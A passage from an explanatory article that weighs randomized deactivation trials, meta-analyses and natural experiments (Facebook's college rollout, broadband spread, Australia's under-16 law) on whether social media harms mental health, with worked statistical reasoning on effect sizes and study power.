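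effect of quitting = difference in average outcome between the assigned groups ÷ difference in compliance between them

If the groups differ by 0.05 SD and the payment cut the first group's use by 80 percent, the estimated effect of quitting completely is 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.06 SD. The estimate applies to people whom the payment persuaded to quit. It also depends on the payment affecting mood only by keeping people off the platform, which is probably not quite true.

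### Six weeks off before the 2020 election

In the autumn of 2020, a group of academics and Meta employees ran a far larger version. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds and asked those who clicked whether they would deactivate for $25 a week. The two parallel experiments included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.

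A random 27 percent of participants were offered $150 to stay off for six weeks, until just after the election on 3 November. The rest, the control group, were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups were offered money to stay off that week, the trial measured the effect of five extra weeks. Meta could see who logged in. During those five weeks, about 90 percent of the control group used the platform on any given day, compared with 15 to 20 percent of the group offered $150.

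Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers reversed the depression and anxiety scores, so that a higher score always meant feeling better, then averaged the three scores into an index.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
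| Improvement in the index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Approximate 95 percent confidence interval | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Happiness | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
| Depression | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Anxiety | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |
| Time saved on the platform | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Share of that time that went to other apps | About three-quarters | All of it |

The intervals in the table, calculated from the paper's other statistics, rule out a large average effect of this particular change. Quitting Facebook moved the median person from the 50th percentile of the index to the 52.4th, and quitting Instagram to the 51.6th. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD. Six weeks without Facebook did about a fifth as much, which may still be worthwhile because quitting is free.

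The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one. The trial was mainly about politics, and mood was one of 61 outcomes. With that many, about three would pass the usual 5 percent test by luck alone. After the researchers corrected for this, the Facebook result still passed easily, but the Instagram result did not. A reader interested only in mental health from the start can reasonably use the uncorrected Instagram result, which had a p-value of 0.016, but it doesn't settle the question.

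The results by age and sex attracted more attention. Facebook's effect came mostly from people over 35. On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD, with an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.18, while the effect in every other group was less than half as large and could have been zero. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences among the four groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). Those weaknesses would normally be a reason to ignore the result, but critics of Instagram had been naming young women as the likely victims for years, so the researchers did not find it by searching through dozens of groups. Though only suggestive, it is probably the best experimental evidence that Instagram is worse for young women than for other people.

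About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their app use. In this group, people who gave up Instagram spent as long on their phones as before, adding a few minutes on each of several other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. The trial therefore compared Instagram with other apps and barely tested the effect of spending time offline. If TikTok is as bad for people as Instagram, swapping one for the other would not improve their mood, and the trial would find no effect even though both were harmful. Participants in the 2018 trial reported a larger shift to offline activities, but they were relying on memory.

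Participants kept WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger and didn't reduce their screen time much, so Allcott and colleagues think the improvement came mostly from differences between using Facebook or Instagram and using other apps. Ranking is only one of those differences, so it may not be what caused the improvement.

An election might also make social media unusually unpleasant. The control groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it. But the benefit of quitting wasn't clearly larger for people who were more involved in politics, which is some evidence against the idea that political posts caused the harm.

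### Everyone knows which group they are in

A drug trial can give half the patients a placebo without anyone knowing who got it, but participants in a trial of quitting Instagram know whether they were told to quit. Those who expect to feel better may do so because of that expectation, or may say they do because they have guessed what the researchers hope to hear, and the results would look the same either way.

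Only a few people would need to answer differently to produce effects this small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, quitting moved answers by 0.038 points on the five-point scale, the same change as if one quitter in 26 had given an answer one step more positive than they otherwise would have. The quitters could also earn $125 more than the control group, which might by itself have made some of them happier.

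The 2020 trial is better protected than most against bias from participants' disappointment or expectations. Everyone had signed up to deactivate and was paid for at least a week of it, so the control group had less reason to feel left out. The three mood questions were part of a long survey about politics, so few people would have guessed that they mattered. Expectations would also have to explain why mood improved among young women who deactivated Instagram and older people who deactivated Facebook. They might, since magazines had already been warning about Instagram and body image, but the leaked documents that made this concern famous came out in September 2021, a year after the trial.

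Smaller trials usually tell the control group to carry on as normal. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes an often-cited Danish trial that assigned 1,095 people either to give up Facebook for a week or to keep using it as usual. Those who gave it up reported more satisfaction with life and better moods, especially if they had been heavy users. But people who volunteer for a study about quitting Facebook and are then told to carry on know what they are being compared with. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, a review of 23 studies, rated 22 of them as low quality, partly for lack of blinding. No trial of this kind could be fully blinded, so the rating makes the field look slightly more careless than it is, but the resulting bias is still real.

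Meta made a similar objection to a trial of its own, according to court filings by school districts suing the company, which Reuters reported on in November 2025. In the 2020 study, called Project Mercury, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to test the effects of quitting Facebook for a week. People who quit reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in the filings. The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result.

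Meta's objection was reasonable, because people who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them will expect to feel better without it. But the same objection applies to almost every trial of quitting, and Meta had the resources to test it. For example, it could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, then checked whether only those who expected to feel better improved. Project Mercury matters more for judging Meta's conduct than for estimating the effect, because Meta was also a partner in the much larger 2020 trial, which found a small benefit in the same direction.

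Outcomes that don't rely on self-report would reduce this problem. A few trials have started to use sleep trackers and memory tests, but depression is measured largely by asking people how they feel, so trials of depression will still have it.

### Who signs up and who drops out

Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 trial, and fewer than two in a thousand ended up in the analysis. Weighting can make the sample match other users on race, education, party and time spent on Facebook, but not on traits such as how much they dread being offline.

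Trials that pay people to quit leave out those who refuse the offer, and it's hard to say which way this biases the result. A person who can't imagine a month without Instagram won't give it up for $25 a week, and may be the person it is hurting most. A housebound user whose friends are all on Facebook will also refuse, but might have been miserable without it. People who already suspect that the app is bad for them are probably more likely to accept.

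Dropout is easier to deal with. In the 2020 trial, 10 percent of Facebook participants and 13 percent of Instagram participants failed to complete the final survey, which is low for this kind of work. But quitters were about two percentage points more likely to complete it than controls, so the researchers calculated limits for how much this could have changed the result. For the lower limit, they assumed the extra finishers were the most cheerful people in the quitting group and removed that many of them. For the upper limit, they removed the gloomiest instead. The lower limit was above zero for Facebook but slightly below zero for Instagram, between −0.010 and −0.025 SD.

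Smaller trials can lose far more people. One asked 600 participants to give up social media for a day, but its analysis included only 297 of them. With half the sample missing, random assignment gives much less assurance that the groups are comparable.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Reviewers who pool these trials have reached conclusions ranging from no effect to a clear benefit. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 SD, which was not statistically significant. Others have since reanalysed that set or assembled their own. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, found a small but significant benefit, and Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Happier Without You?*, found a slightly larger benefit. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) found no effect. The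 most recent review is *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, from June 2026.

In this table, a positive number means that people did better with less social media.

| Review | What it pooled | Effect in SDs, with 95 percent interval where known |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 experiments | 0.088 (−0.03 to 0.21) |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles, 5,544 people | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |
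| Liu and colleagues | Randomised trials of social media "detox" | 0.23 |
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 studies of complete abstinence | No significant effect |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 studies, 7,160 people | Depression 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32); anxiety 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34) |

The intervals overlap a good deal, so the disagreement is partly about whether a result just missed significance. Ferguson's result is "not significant", which means the average could be slightly negative or as high as 0.21.

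The interval for Ferguson comes from Jané (2024), *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, a blog post by a statistician with no stake in the social media debate. Jané reproduced the headline figure of 0.088 and pointed out that it is an average over experiments with very different true effects. Jané estimates that 95 percent of those effects lie between −0.41 and 0.59, so some kinds of quitting could be quite good for people and others bad for them.

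The experiments differed. Seven of the 27 were not about quitting, and most of those had people look at social media, often for a few minutes. Ferguson also merged each study's outcomes into one number, so depression, loneliness and passing moods might all go into the same average. Hancock's meta-analysis of surveys had the same problem.

In *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, Rausch and Haidt found what look like plain mistakes in how Ferguson's meta-analysis treated individual studies. Its strongest evidence in favour of social media came from an experiment in which 40 people spent half an hour on each of four activities: walking on a treadmill, studying, using social media and sitting in a quiet room doing nothing. Their mood fell while they used social media, but Ferguson counted this as a benefit because it fell further while they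 did nothing. Andrew Lepp, one of the experimenters, endorsed Rausch and Haidt's description of the study. Ferguson replied, "I'm comfortable with my interpretation", but agreed that he had counted the 40 participants as 80.

In another trial on the list, the quitters cut their use by 58 percent, but the control group, which had been told to cut by 10 percent, cut by 50 percent, so the trial compared two groups that had both reduced their use by at least half. A third trial took phones away from pupils for only one school day. These objections are mostly convincing, but they come from people who already believed in the harm, and all the errors they list would make the effect look smaller than it is. Someone who doubted the harm might have found errors that make it look larger.

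Much of the argument has been about how long people stay off social media. In an earlier post, Rausch and Haidt sorted Ferguson's studies by length and argued that very short breaks mostly measure withdrawal. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) made a similar split in a journal article, *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, and dropped the seven studies that weren't about cutting down. They found that breaks of less than a week made people worse off by 0.175 SD, while breaks of a week or longer made them better off by 0.156 SD. They suggested that the best length might be around three weeks.

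Withdrawal is a plausible explanation, but the statistical evidence for it is fragile. Only four studies lasted less than a week, and one of them is the school phone trial, which Rausch and Haidt wanted to exclude. Jané put the average for those four at −0.172, but a more cautious method gave an interval from −0.44 to 0.10, which includes zero. When Jané fitted a straight line to all 20 studies, an extra week of abstinence made no difference. Thrul and colleagues fitted a curve to 19 of them and found that length did matter. Both results can be right, because a straight-line fit may look flat if the benefit rises for three weeks and then falls.

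But the far end of that line depends on a single ten-week trial with 121 students, reported in Collis and Eggers (2022), *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*. The trial limited half of the students to ten minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Those students moved to instant messaging, spent no less time on their devices overall and felt no better. This trial alone is too little evidence to conclude that the benefits of quitting wear off after a month.

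The later reviews disagree about whether longer trials show larger effects. Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern by length, and Lemahieu and colleagues found that four weeks worked no better than one, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. But the 2026 review found larger effects on depression in longer trials. Lemahieu and colleagues looked only at complete abstinence and measured good moods, bad moods and satisfaction with life, while the 2026 review included trials of cutting down and counted depression separately. Perhaps cutting down is better for people than quitting because they keep in touch with their friends. The ten studies Lemahieu and colleagues reviewed may also have been too few to detect an effect of length.

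A larger worry is the size of the trials. Without adjustment for how people felt at the start, the 95 percent interval around the result of an evenly split trial extends this far on each side:

1.96 × 2 ÷ √(number of participants)

A trial of 140 people can reach significance only if it finds an effect of at least 0.33 SD, several times what the 2020 trial found. If researchers or journals prefer to publish significant results, the small trials that get published will be the ones that overestimated the effect. Before 2020 there had been few trials of any size. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people stayed off for at least a week, with effects ranging from 0.02 SD to 0.47 SD, the largest from a trial with 140 participants. The weighted average was 0.11 SD, about twice the effect in the 2020 trial.

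Burnell's review covers 5,544 people and the 2026 review 7,160, so neither can include the 31,282 who finished the 2020 trial. Adding that trial would sharply lower both averages but not necessarily make them more accurate, because many of the small trials asked people to cut down on all social media, which should have a larger effect than swapping Instagram for TikTok. For a typical young adult who takes a few weeks off, a benefit of 0.05 to 0.2 SD seems a fair estimate, with much better evidence for the low end.

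A trial now under way should be less exposed to selective publication. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which some of the more than 8,000 participants, from 23 countries, will cut down on social media for two weeks. *Nature* accepted the paper in principle before the main data collection, so it can't reject the study for finding no effect. Data collection was due to run throughout 2026, followed by a second round of peer review. With two equal groups, 8,000 people would give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.06 SD. The trial will also show whether results from Americans and Europeans hold in poorer countries, where people may use social media differently.

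### Hardly any of them are teenagers

Every study in Burnell's review used college students or adults, with an average age of 23. The youngest participants in the 2020 trial were 18. The surveys suggest that younger adolescents are more vulnerable, so the adult results could underestimate the effect on them, but we can't calculate that effect from the adult results.

*Innovations in Practice* reports one of the few randomised trials with school pupils. The trial assigned 82 British teenagers aged 13 to 18 to one of three groups. For 21 days, one group gave up smartphones and social media, another did the same but got a basic phone for calls and texts, and the third carried on as usual. At the end, one or both of the groups that quit had somewhat better sleep, fewer depressive symptoms, less stress and better working memory than the third, but these differences had gone two months later.

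This was a pilot to test whether teenagers would tolerate losing their phones. Most did, and 13 percent dropped out. With groups of 26 and 30, an effect would have to be about half a standard deviation to stand out from chance, so the trial could not have detected anything like the effects found in adults. Because it took away the whole phone, any improvement in the pupils' sleep may have had little to do with social media.

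*Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) reports these decreases from a trial with 220 distressed young people. Distressed people may well benefit more from cutting down. The 2018 trial found larger benefits among people who felt worse at the start, but the 2020 trial, which had many times as many participants, found no significant difference.

Two better-known studies of young people are weaker than these. One, by Calvert and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), tested a one-week "detox". Young adults aged 18 to 24 chose whether to take part, and among the 295 who did, symptoms of depression fell by about 25 percent and symptoms of anxiety by 16 percent. But the study had no randomly assigned control group, and people who sign up for a detox often do so at a bad moment and would have felt better a week later anyway. In the 2020 trial, the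 control groups' mood changed over the election by more than the effect of quitting Facebook, and without a control group a researcher could not have separated the two.

The British government's pilots are even weaker as causal evidence, as Savanta, the company that ran them, openly acknowledges. Its *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes a month in which 13- to 17-year-olds either limited each app to 15 minutes a day, went without social media from 9pm to 7am, deleted the apps or changed nothing. Savanta grouped participants according to their preferences, and some who couldn't stand their group's rules followed another group's instead. Savanta interviewed the teenagers and their parents but measured no outcomes to compare. The month included a school holiday with good weather, and the prime minister announced a social media ban on 15 June, while the final interviews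 were still going on.

Many of the teenagers said they slept better and felt calmer after a first week of irritability, which some parents likened to withdrawal. That fits the idea that very short trials measure people when they feel worst. Many also felt cut off, because their friends were still making plans on Snapchat. A school-wide trial could remove that problem, and one is being prepared in Bradford. The pilots are a useful guide to what families will tolerate. The night-time curfew was the easiest restriction to enforce and the one families most often said they would keep.

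Even a large, well-run trial in which 14-year-olds quit social media would measure the effect of stopping, while the harm claim is mostly about the effect of starting. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, imagines a girl who joined young and, after two years of heavy use, can't stop comparing herself with other people. Quitting for three weeks may do little to cure her of the habit, but three weeks of use might be enough to give it to a boy who has never used social media. Quitting could then bring only a small benefit even if joining had done a lot of harm. Felton adds that the gains from quitting might fade as the novelty wears off.

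No ethics committee would let researchers press children to join Instagram to find out whether it harms them. Researchers could recruit children who haven't joined yet and encourage a random half to wait, but they would have to keep encouraging them for years to get a useful answer.

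## How to read natural experiments: Facebook's arrival, broadband and Australia's age limit

Trials in which people quit social media can't show what happens when a whole college or town starts using it together. Natural experiments sometimes can, because companies and governments have opened or restricted access for large groups at once. Facebook opened to American colleges in batches from 2004. Telephone companies brought broadband to some towns years before others. In December 2025, Australia began requiring ten platforms to take steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. None of these changes was random, so the reliability of the results depends on the comparison group.

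### Comparing two changes

Researchers usually analyse such events with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change over time in a group that the event affected and subtract the change in a group that it didn't:

effect = (after − before in the affected group) − (after − before in the comparison group)

For *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed teenagers just before the law took effect and again about three months later. The table shows how many used social media every day.

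| Age at the second survey | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15, covered by the law | 78% | 69% | −9 points |
| 16 and over, not covered | 80% | 89% | +9 points |

The difference-in-differences is −9 − 9, or −18 points, twice the drop in the younger group. The extra 9 points come from assuming that without the law, the 14- and 15-year-olds would have increased their use as much as the older teenagers did. Every study of this kind depends on this parallel trends assumption. The groups may start at different levels, because the subtraction removes that gap.

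Here the assumption is doubtful. The older group had only about 100 members, and some of the jump in their use is probably chance. The law also covered 12- and 13-year-olds, whose daily use fell only from 51 to 49 percent. If use among the 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have stayed flat, the law's effect was 9 points rather than 18. Barnes and colleagues did not use this method for their main analysis. Two surveys are too few to check the assumption. With several earlier surveys, researchers can at least see whether the groups were moving in parallel before the event.

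### Facebook reaches the colleges

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) studies Facebook's spread across American colleges. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted only people with an email address from a college on its list, so students elsewhere couldn't join until their college was added. The researchers collected opening dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list the newest ones. They also obtained more than 430,000 responses to the National College Health Assessment, a health survey of American students, from seventeen rounds between spring 2000 and spring 2008.

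The survey did not ask who used Facebook, but nearly everyone did. By September 2005, about 85 percent of students at colleges with access had a profile, and a few months later nearly three-quarters of users were logging in every day. Braghieri and colleagues estimated the effect of Facebook's arrival on all students at a college, including those who never joined. In outline, their model was

symptoms = usual level at that college + usual level in that survey round + β × (1 if the college has Facebook, 0 if not) + the student's own characteristics

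The first term removes lasting differences between colleges, and the second removes changes that affected students everywhere, such as a recession. β is the effect of Facebook if outcomes at the colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel.

To avoid picking favourable outcomes, the researchers used every survey question about recent mental health. Most were about symptoms of depression, such as exhaustion, hopelessness and attempted suicide. Others covered anxiety, eating disorders and seasonal depression, as well as diagnoses, therapy and medication for depression. The researchers put the answers on a common scale and averaged them into one index. In a separate sample of more than 500 students, the index had a correlation of 0.66 with a standard depression questionnaire.

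Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. The researchers calculate that an effect of this size would raise the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent and is about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. Symptoms of depression and anxiety rose most, while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed. The effect seemed larger among women, though the evidence for that is only suggestive.

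The main threat to this result is that Facebook did not choose colleges at random. It began with selective ones, whose students already reported worse mental health. If their mental health was also getting worse faster, the estimated effect of Facebook would wrongly include that difference. Braghieri and colleagues looked for such a trend in the eight semesters before Facebook arrived and found none. When they allowed each batch of colleges to have its own steady trend, the estimated effect fell only slightly, to 0.077 SD.

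They also dealt with a flaw that economists had recently found in the standard model. When places get something at different times, the model partly compares the latest places with those that already have it. If the harm grows with time, the earlier places are still getting worse, so they are a poor baseline. Four newer methods leave out those comparisons, and all four showed harm that grew over the first semesters.

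Perhaps the most convincing check compares students at the same college in the same semester. In early 2006, a first-year at Harvard had had access to Facebook for one full semester, and a final-year student for more than three. Students with longer access reported worse mental health than their year of study alone would predict. This comparison no longer depends on mental health moving in parallel across colleges, but it does depend on the usual gap between first-years and final-years being similar everywhere. By this method, five semesters of access raised the chance of a depression diagnosis by about 32 percent.

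Students didn't leave fewer of the sensitive questions blank after Facebook arrived, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that Facebook simply made them more willing to admit to feeling bad.

The colleges got access in only four batches, one each semester from spring 2004 to autumn 2005, so another event that affected one batch around the time it got access could be mistaken for an effect of Facebook. The researchers dropped each batch in turn and got similar results, which makes this less likely. Only about 37 percent of the students invited to take the surveys responded. Still, this is probably the best evidence that a social network can worsen the mental health of a whole community of young adults. Unlike participants in the trials of quitting, the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

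The study also suggests how the harm came about. Facebook's arrival harmed students more if they lived off campus or had credit card debt, perhaps because they felt their lives compared badly with other people's. After it arrived, students' estimates of how much their peers drank rose, although their own reported drinking changed much less. Profiles at the time were full of cheerful references to alcohol, and students seem to have taken them as typical. Braghieri and colleagues found no clear evidence for the rival explanation that Facebook harmed students by distracting them.

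They also make a much bolder estimate, that Facebook's arrival could explain about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among American college students between 2000 and 2019. Severe depression rose by about 12 percentage points over that period, and Facebook's arrival raised it by about 3. The estimate assumes that students kept using Facebook at the same rate, that its effect stayed the same for about fifteen years and that the harm did not accumulate. The researchers call these assumptions strong, and their finding about longer access casts doubt on the last one.

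### A social network without a ranked feed

For the argument about AI, the most important fact about this study is that the colleges joined Facebook before it had a News Feed. The last batch joined about a year before the News Feed launched in September 2006. The News Feed gathered friends' activity on one page and later became Facebook's ranked feed. The earlier site had profiles and friend lists, but *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that it had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Students had to visit a friend's page to see what that friend had been doing.

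The surveys continued until spring 2008, so some respondents had News Feed. But the estimated effect of Facebook's arrival comes mainly from comparisons with colleges that were still waiting for it, and soon none were left. Facebook had opened to more than 800 colleges by 2005, according to *Assembling thefacebook* (2015). The four newer methods compare only with colleges that were still waiting, so they measure the effect of the site as it was before News Feed, and they still show harm. The estimates for five semesters of access are a partial exception, since no student could have had Facebook that long before autumn 2006.

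This is therefore good evidence for the harm claim but no evidence for the attribution claim, that misaligned recommenders damage mental health, because no recommender was choosing what students saw from their friends. If anything, it shows that a social network can do damage without one, because people present a flattering version of their lives and their friends believe it.

Braghieri and colleagues put the personalised, ranked feed first on their list of later changes whose effects they couldn't measure. They suspect that ranking made things worse, because users now see the most interesting parts of their friends' lives without having to look for them. But they add that comparing themselves with others may hurt users less now that Facebook shows them much more than their own classmates. Both ideas are plausible, but the college data can't test them.

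### Broadband as a stand-in for social media

Most of the other natural experiments use the spread of fast internet as a stand-in for the spread of social media. Haidt and Rausch consider this reasonable because photos and videos loaded very slowly before broadband.

*Lost in the Net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2022) uses Italian towns' distance from major telephone exchanges to predict when they would get broadband, then compares how hospital diagnoses of mental disorders changed in nearer and more distant places. A town could get broadband only through a fibre link to a major exchange, so towns close to one tended to get it sooner. The exchanges were in place long before the internet. At the end of 2000 only 117 of some 8,100 municipalities had broadband, and by the end of 2005 about half did. Towns near an exchange may also be richer or more urban, but the comparison is still valid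 as long as such differences did not start to affect mental health in a new way when broadband came.

The hospital records covered everyone born between 1974 and 1995 whom an Italian hospital treated for a mental disorder between 2001 and 2013. Broadband had no significant effect on this group as a whole, but diagnoses rose among those born from 1985 onwards, who were 16 or younger in 2001. Unlike the trials of quitting, this study does not depend on people's descriptions of their own moods. Self-harm and compulsory admissions rose too, so people reading about their symptoms online and asking for help is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

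*The effect of broadband Internet on the gender gap in mental health* (Golin, 2022) applied a similar approach to adults in Germany. *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernández-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022) followed the spread of optic fibre across Spanish provinces from 2007 to 2019. The table also includes a British study by McDool and colleagues, which Donati and colleagues summarise, and the American studies that Haidt and Rausch describe.

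| Country | Outcome | Effect of faster internet |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Adults' reports of their own mental health | Worse for women only, mostly younger ones |
| Italy | Hospital diagnoses | More depression, anxiety, drug abuse and personality disorders in both sexes among the young; more eating and sleep disorders in females only |
| Spain | Adolescents' hospital diagnoses | More among girls, no clear change among boys |
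| England | Children's feelings about themselves | Worse about their appearance, especially girls |
| United States | Suicide rates | Higher |
| United States, 2009–2019 | Suicidal behaviour among teenagers | More, linked to bullying and body dissatisfaction in girls and to lost sleep in boys |
| United States, 2000–2008 | Wellbeing, suicide and health | Better on all three |

These studies measure hospital diagnoses, suicides and survey scores, so their results can't easily be compared with each other or with the 0.085 SD for Facebook. All but one found harm, generally among young people and often greater for women and girls.

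But a teenager whose home gets fast broadband gains access to online games, pornography, gambling and endless video as well as social media, and their parents may find better jobs or lose jobs in shops. These studies measure the effect of social media only if none of those other changes affects mental health.

Italy is the clearest case where that doesn't hold. Facebook had fewer than 5 million users there at the beginning of 2009 and reached about 20 million only at the end of 2011, when the main sample ended. Donati and colleagues conclude from this that the internet can damage mental health in ways other than through social media. Haidt and Rausch include the study in their case against social media, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

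Spain is a better fit because most of its fibre arrived when Instagram was already popular. Girls with faster internet showed more addictive use and spent less time sleeping, doing homework and seeing friends and family. But the researchers found no rise in online bullying, and girls can also lose sleep watching television series online. The difference between girls and boys is probably the strongest reason to suspect social media specifically, since girls use it more heavily. But girls may just be more sensitive to losing sleep or seeing less of their friends.

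In the American study that points the other way, wellbeing improved and suicides fell as broadband spread between 2000 and 2008. The researchers attributed this mainly to the local economy, since places with broadband had lower unemployment, less poverty and more business activity. Haidt and Rausch cite that explanation as a reason not to count the study against their view. The study period also ended before many teenagers had smartphones, so it is weak evidence about Instagram. But if broadband can change a local economy enough to prevent suicides, it is a poor proxy for social media use in the other studies too. Economic gains may be hiding some of the harm in those studies, or some other effect of the internet may be causing it.

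### Australia's age limit

Australia's law looks like a much cleaner experiment because it applies only to social media and only to people under 16. Since 10 December 2025, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X, YouTube and four other platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Under-16s can still view content that doesn't require an account.

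Barnes and colleagues recruited 436 teenagers aged 12 to 16 and surveyed 408 of them again after about three months. More than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms, most of them through their own accounts. Some used a fake account or somebody else's, but only 2 or 3 percent hid their location with a VPN or proxy server. They had little need to, since a third of those still using the platforms said that no platform had checked their age, and the most common check was to ask them how old they were.

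The researchers' main analysis used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cutoff with people just above it. Teenagers aged 15 years and 10 months are much like those aged 16 years and 2 months, except that the law covers only the younger group, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would suggest that the law was working. They found no clear jump. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83.

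An interval that wide rules out very few effect sizes. The study compared 49 teenagers below the cutoff with 38 above it, and the researchers had planned it to detect a difference of 45 points. The comparison was also blurred because they grouped participants by age at the second survey. Anyone who had turned 16 since December counted as not covered, even though the law had applied to them for part of the three months. The finding that most under-16s were still online is much more informative than the lack of a jump at the cutoff.

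For the larger official evaluation, researchers surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and their parents before the law took effect, and plan to follow them for more than two years. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the first results, from 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered again in March and April. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share who had used at least one of the platforms in the past four weeks fell by less than half as much, from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age.

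Some of the children's time seems to have moved to messaging apps. Stanford University's Social Media Lab is the evaluation's lead academic partner. Its summary, the Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, reports that the share who used these apps at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent. But the first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place in term time, so the season may explain part of the rise. The evaluation has no comparison group of older teenagers that could be used to estimate and subtract seasonal changes.

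Sleep quality, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing did not change. People who doubt that social media is harmful may be tempted to cite this, but a short calculation shows why they shouldn't. Suppose that quitting improves a teenager's mental health by 0.2 SD, which is near the top of the range from the trials. If a law gets 10 percent of children to quit and does nothing for the rest, the average child improves by

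0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 SD

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two separate groups, using the usual 5 percent test, a researcher would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 39,000 children in each group

Use actually fell by 4.4 points, so the expected improvement was under 0.01 SD, and detecting it would take about 200,000 children in each group. By contrast, when Facebook arrived at a college, use rose from zero to about 85 percent. If the harm per user was also 0.2 SD, the average student would have got worse by 0.17 SD, nearly twenty times the change expected from the Australian law. This difference in size explains why the college study could find an effect when the Australian surveys could not.

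The commissioner's evaluation has the advantage of surveying the same children each time, so lasting differences between them cancel out. The formula does not account for this. If children's scores in the two surveys have a correlation of 0.7, a sample of 803 could reliably detect a change of about 0.09 SD at the evaluation's strict 1 percent threshold, and all 4,121 could detect about 0.04 SD. Both changes are still well above the likely effect, unless changing a whole group's use at once does far more for each child than quitting alone.

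In a small sign that the group might be changing, the share of children who said that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. But children's beliefs about each other have changed much more than their behavior. Pazzanese's *Lessons from Australia's social media ban for kids* describes a separate working paper that found nearly three-quarters of 14- and 15-year-olds still using social media, largely because their friends were.

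The law will become a better experiment only if platforms enforce it. The eSafety Commissioner has moved towards enforcement and plans surveys until late 2027, with larger samples than the first follow-up. Later reports may compare children who lost their accounts with children who kept them. Those groups will differ in use by much more than 4 points, but the comparison would be confounded, as ordinary surveys are, because children who keep their accounts are likely to be keener users or to have more permissive parents.

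## How to get from one person's effect to a generation's mental health

Haidt and Rausch draw two conclusions from the surveys, trials and natural experiments. On what they call the product safety question, they conclude that ordinary use of social media is not reasonably safe for teenagers today. On the historical trends question, which is the one the scale claim is about, they conclude that the spread of always-available social media in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm among adolescents in many Western countries. They admit that this second conclusion is harder to prove.

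People often confuse the question of whether social media harms individual teenagers with the question of whether it caused the rise in teenage mental health problems. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the US Senate that a National Academies of Sciences report did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent mental health at the population level. Haidt and Rausch reply that this concerns only the historical question, and that the same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals. They are right that the two questions can have different answers, because a product can hurt many teenagers without being the reason that rates went up, for example if it replaced something equally bad.

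But Haidt and Rausch also treat their answer to the first question as evidence on the second. They estimate that social media directly harms more than ten million American adolescents a year, through harms such as bullying, sexual extortion and lost sleep, and argue that harm to so many people must change national figures. The estimate doesn't account for harm that would have happened anyway. They calculate that 17.5 million American teenagers would say social media hurts their sleep, but teenagers before social media also stayed up late with televisions and telephones. Social media's effect on the trend depends on how many more teenagers lose sleep than would have without it.

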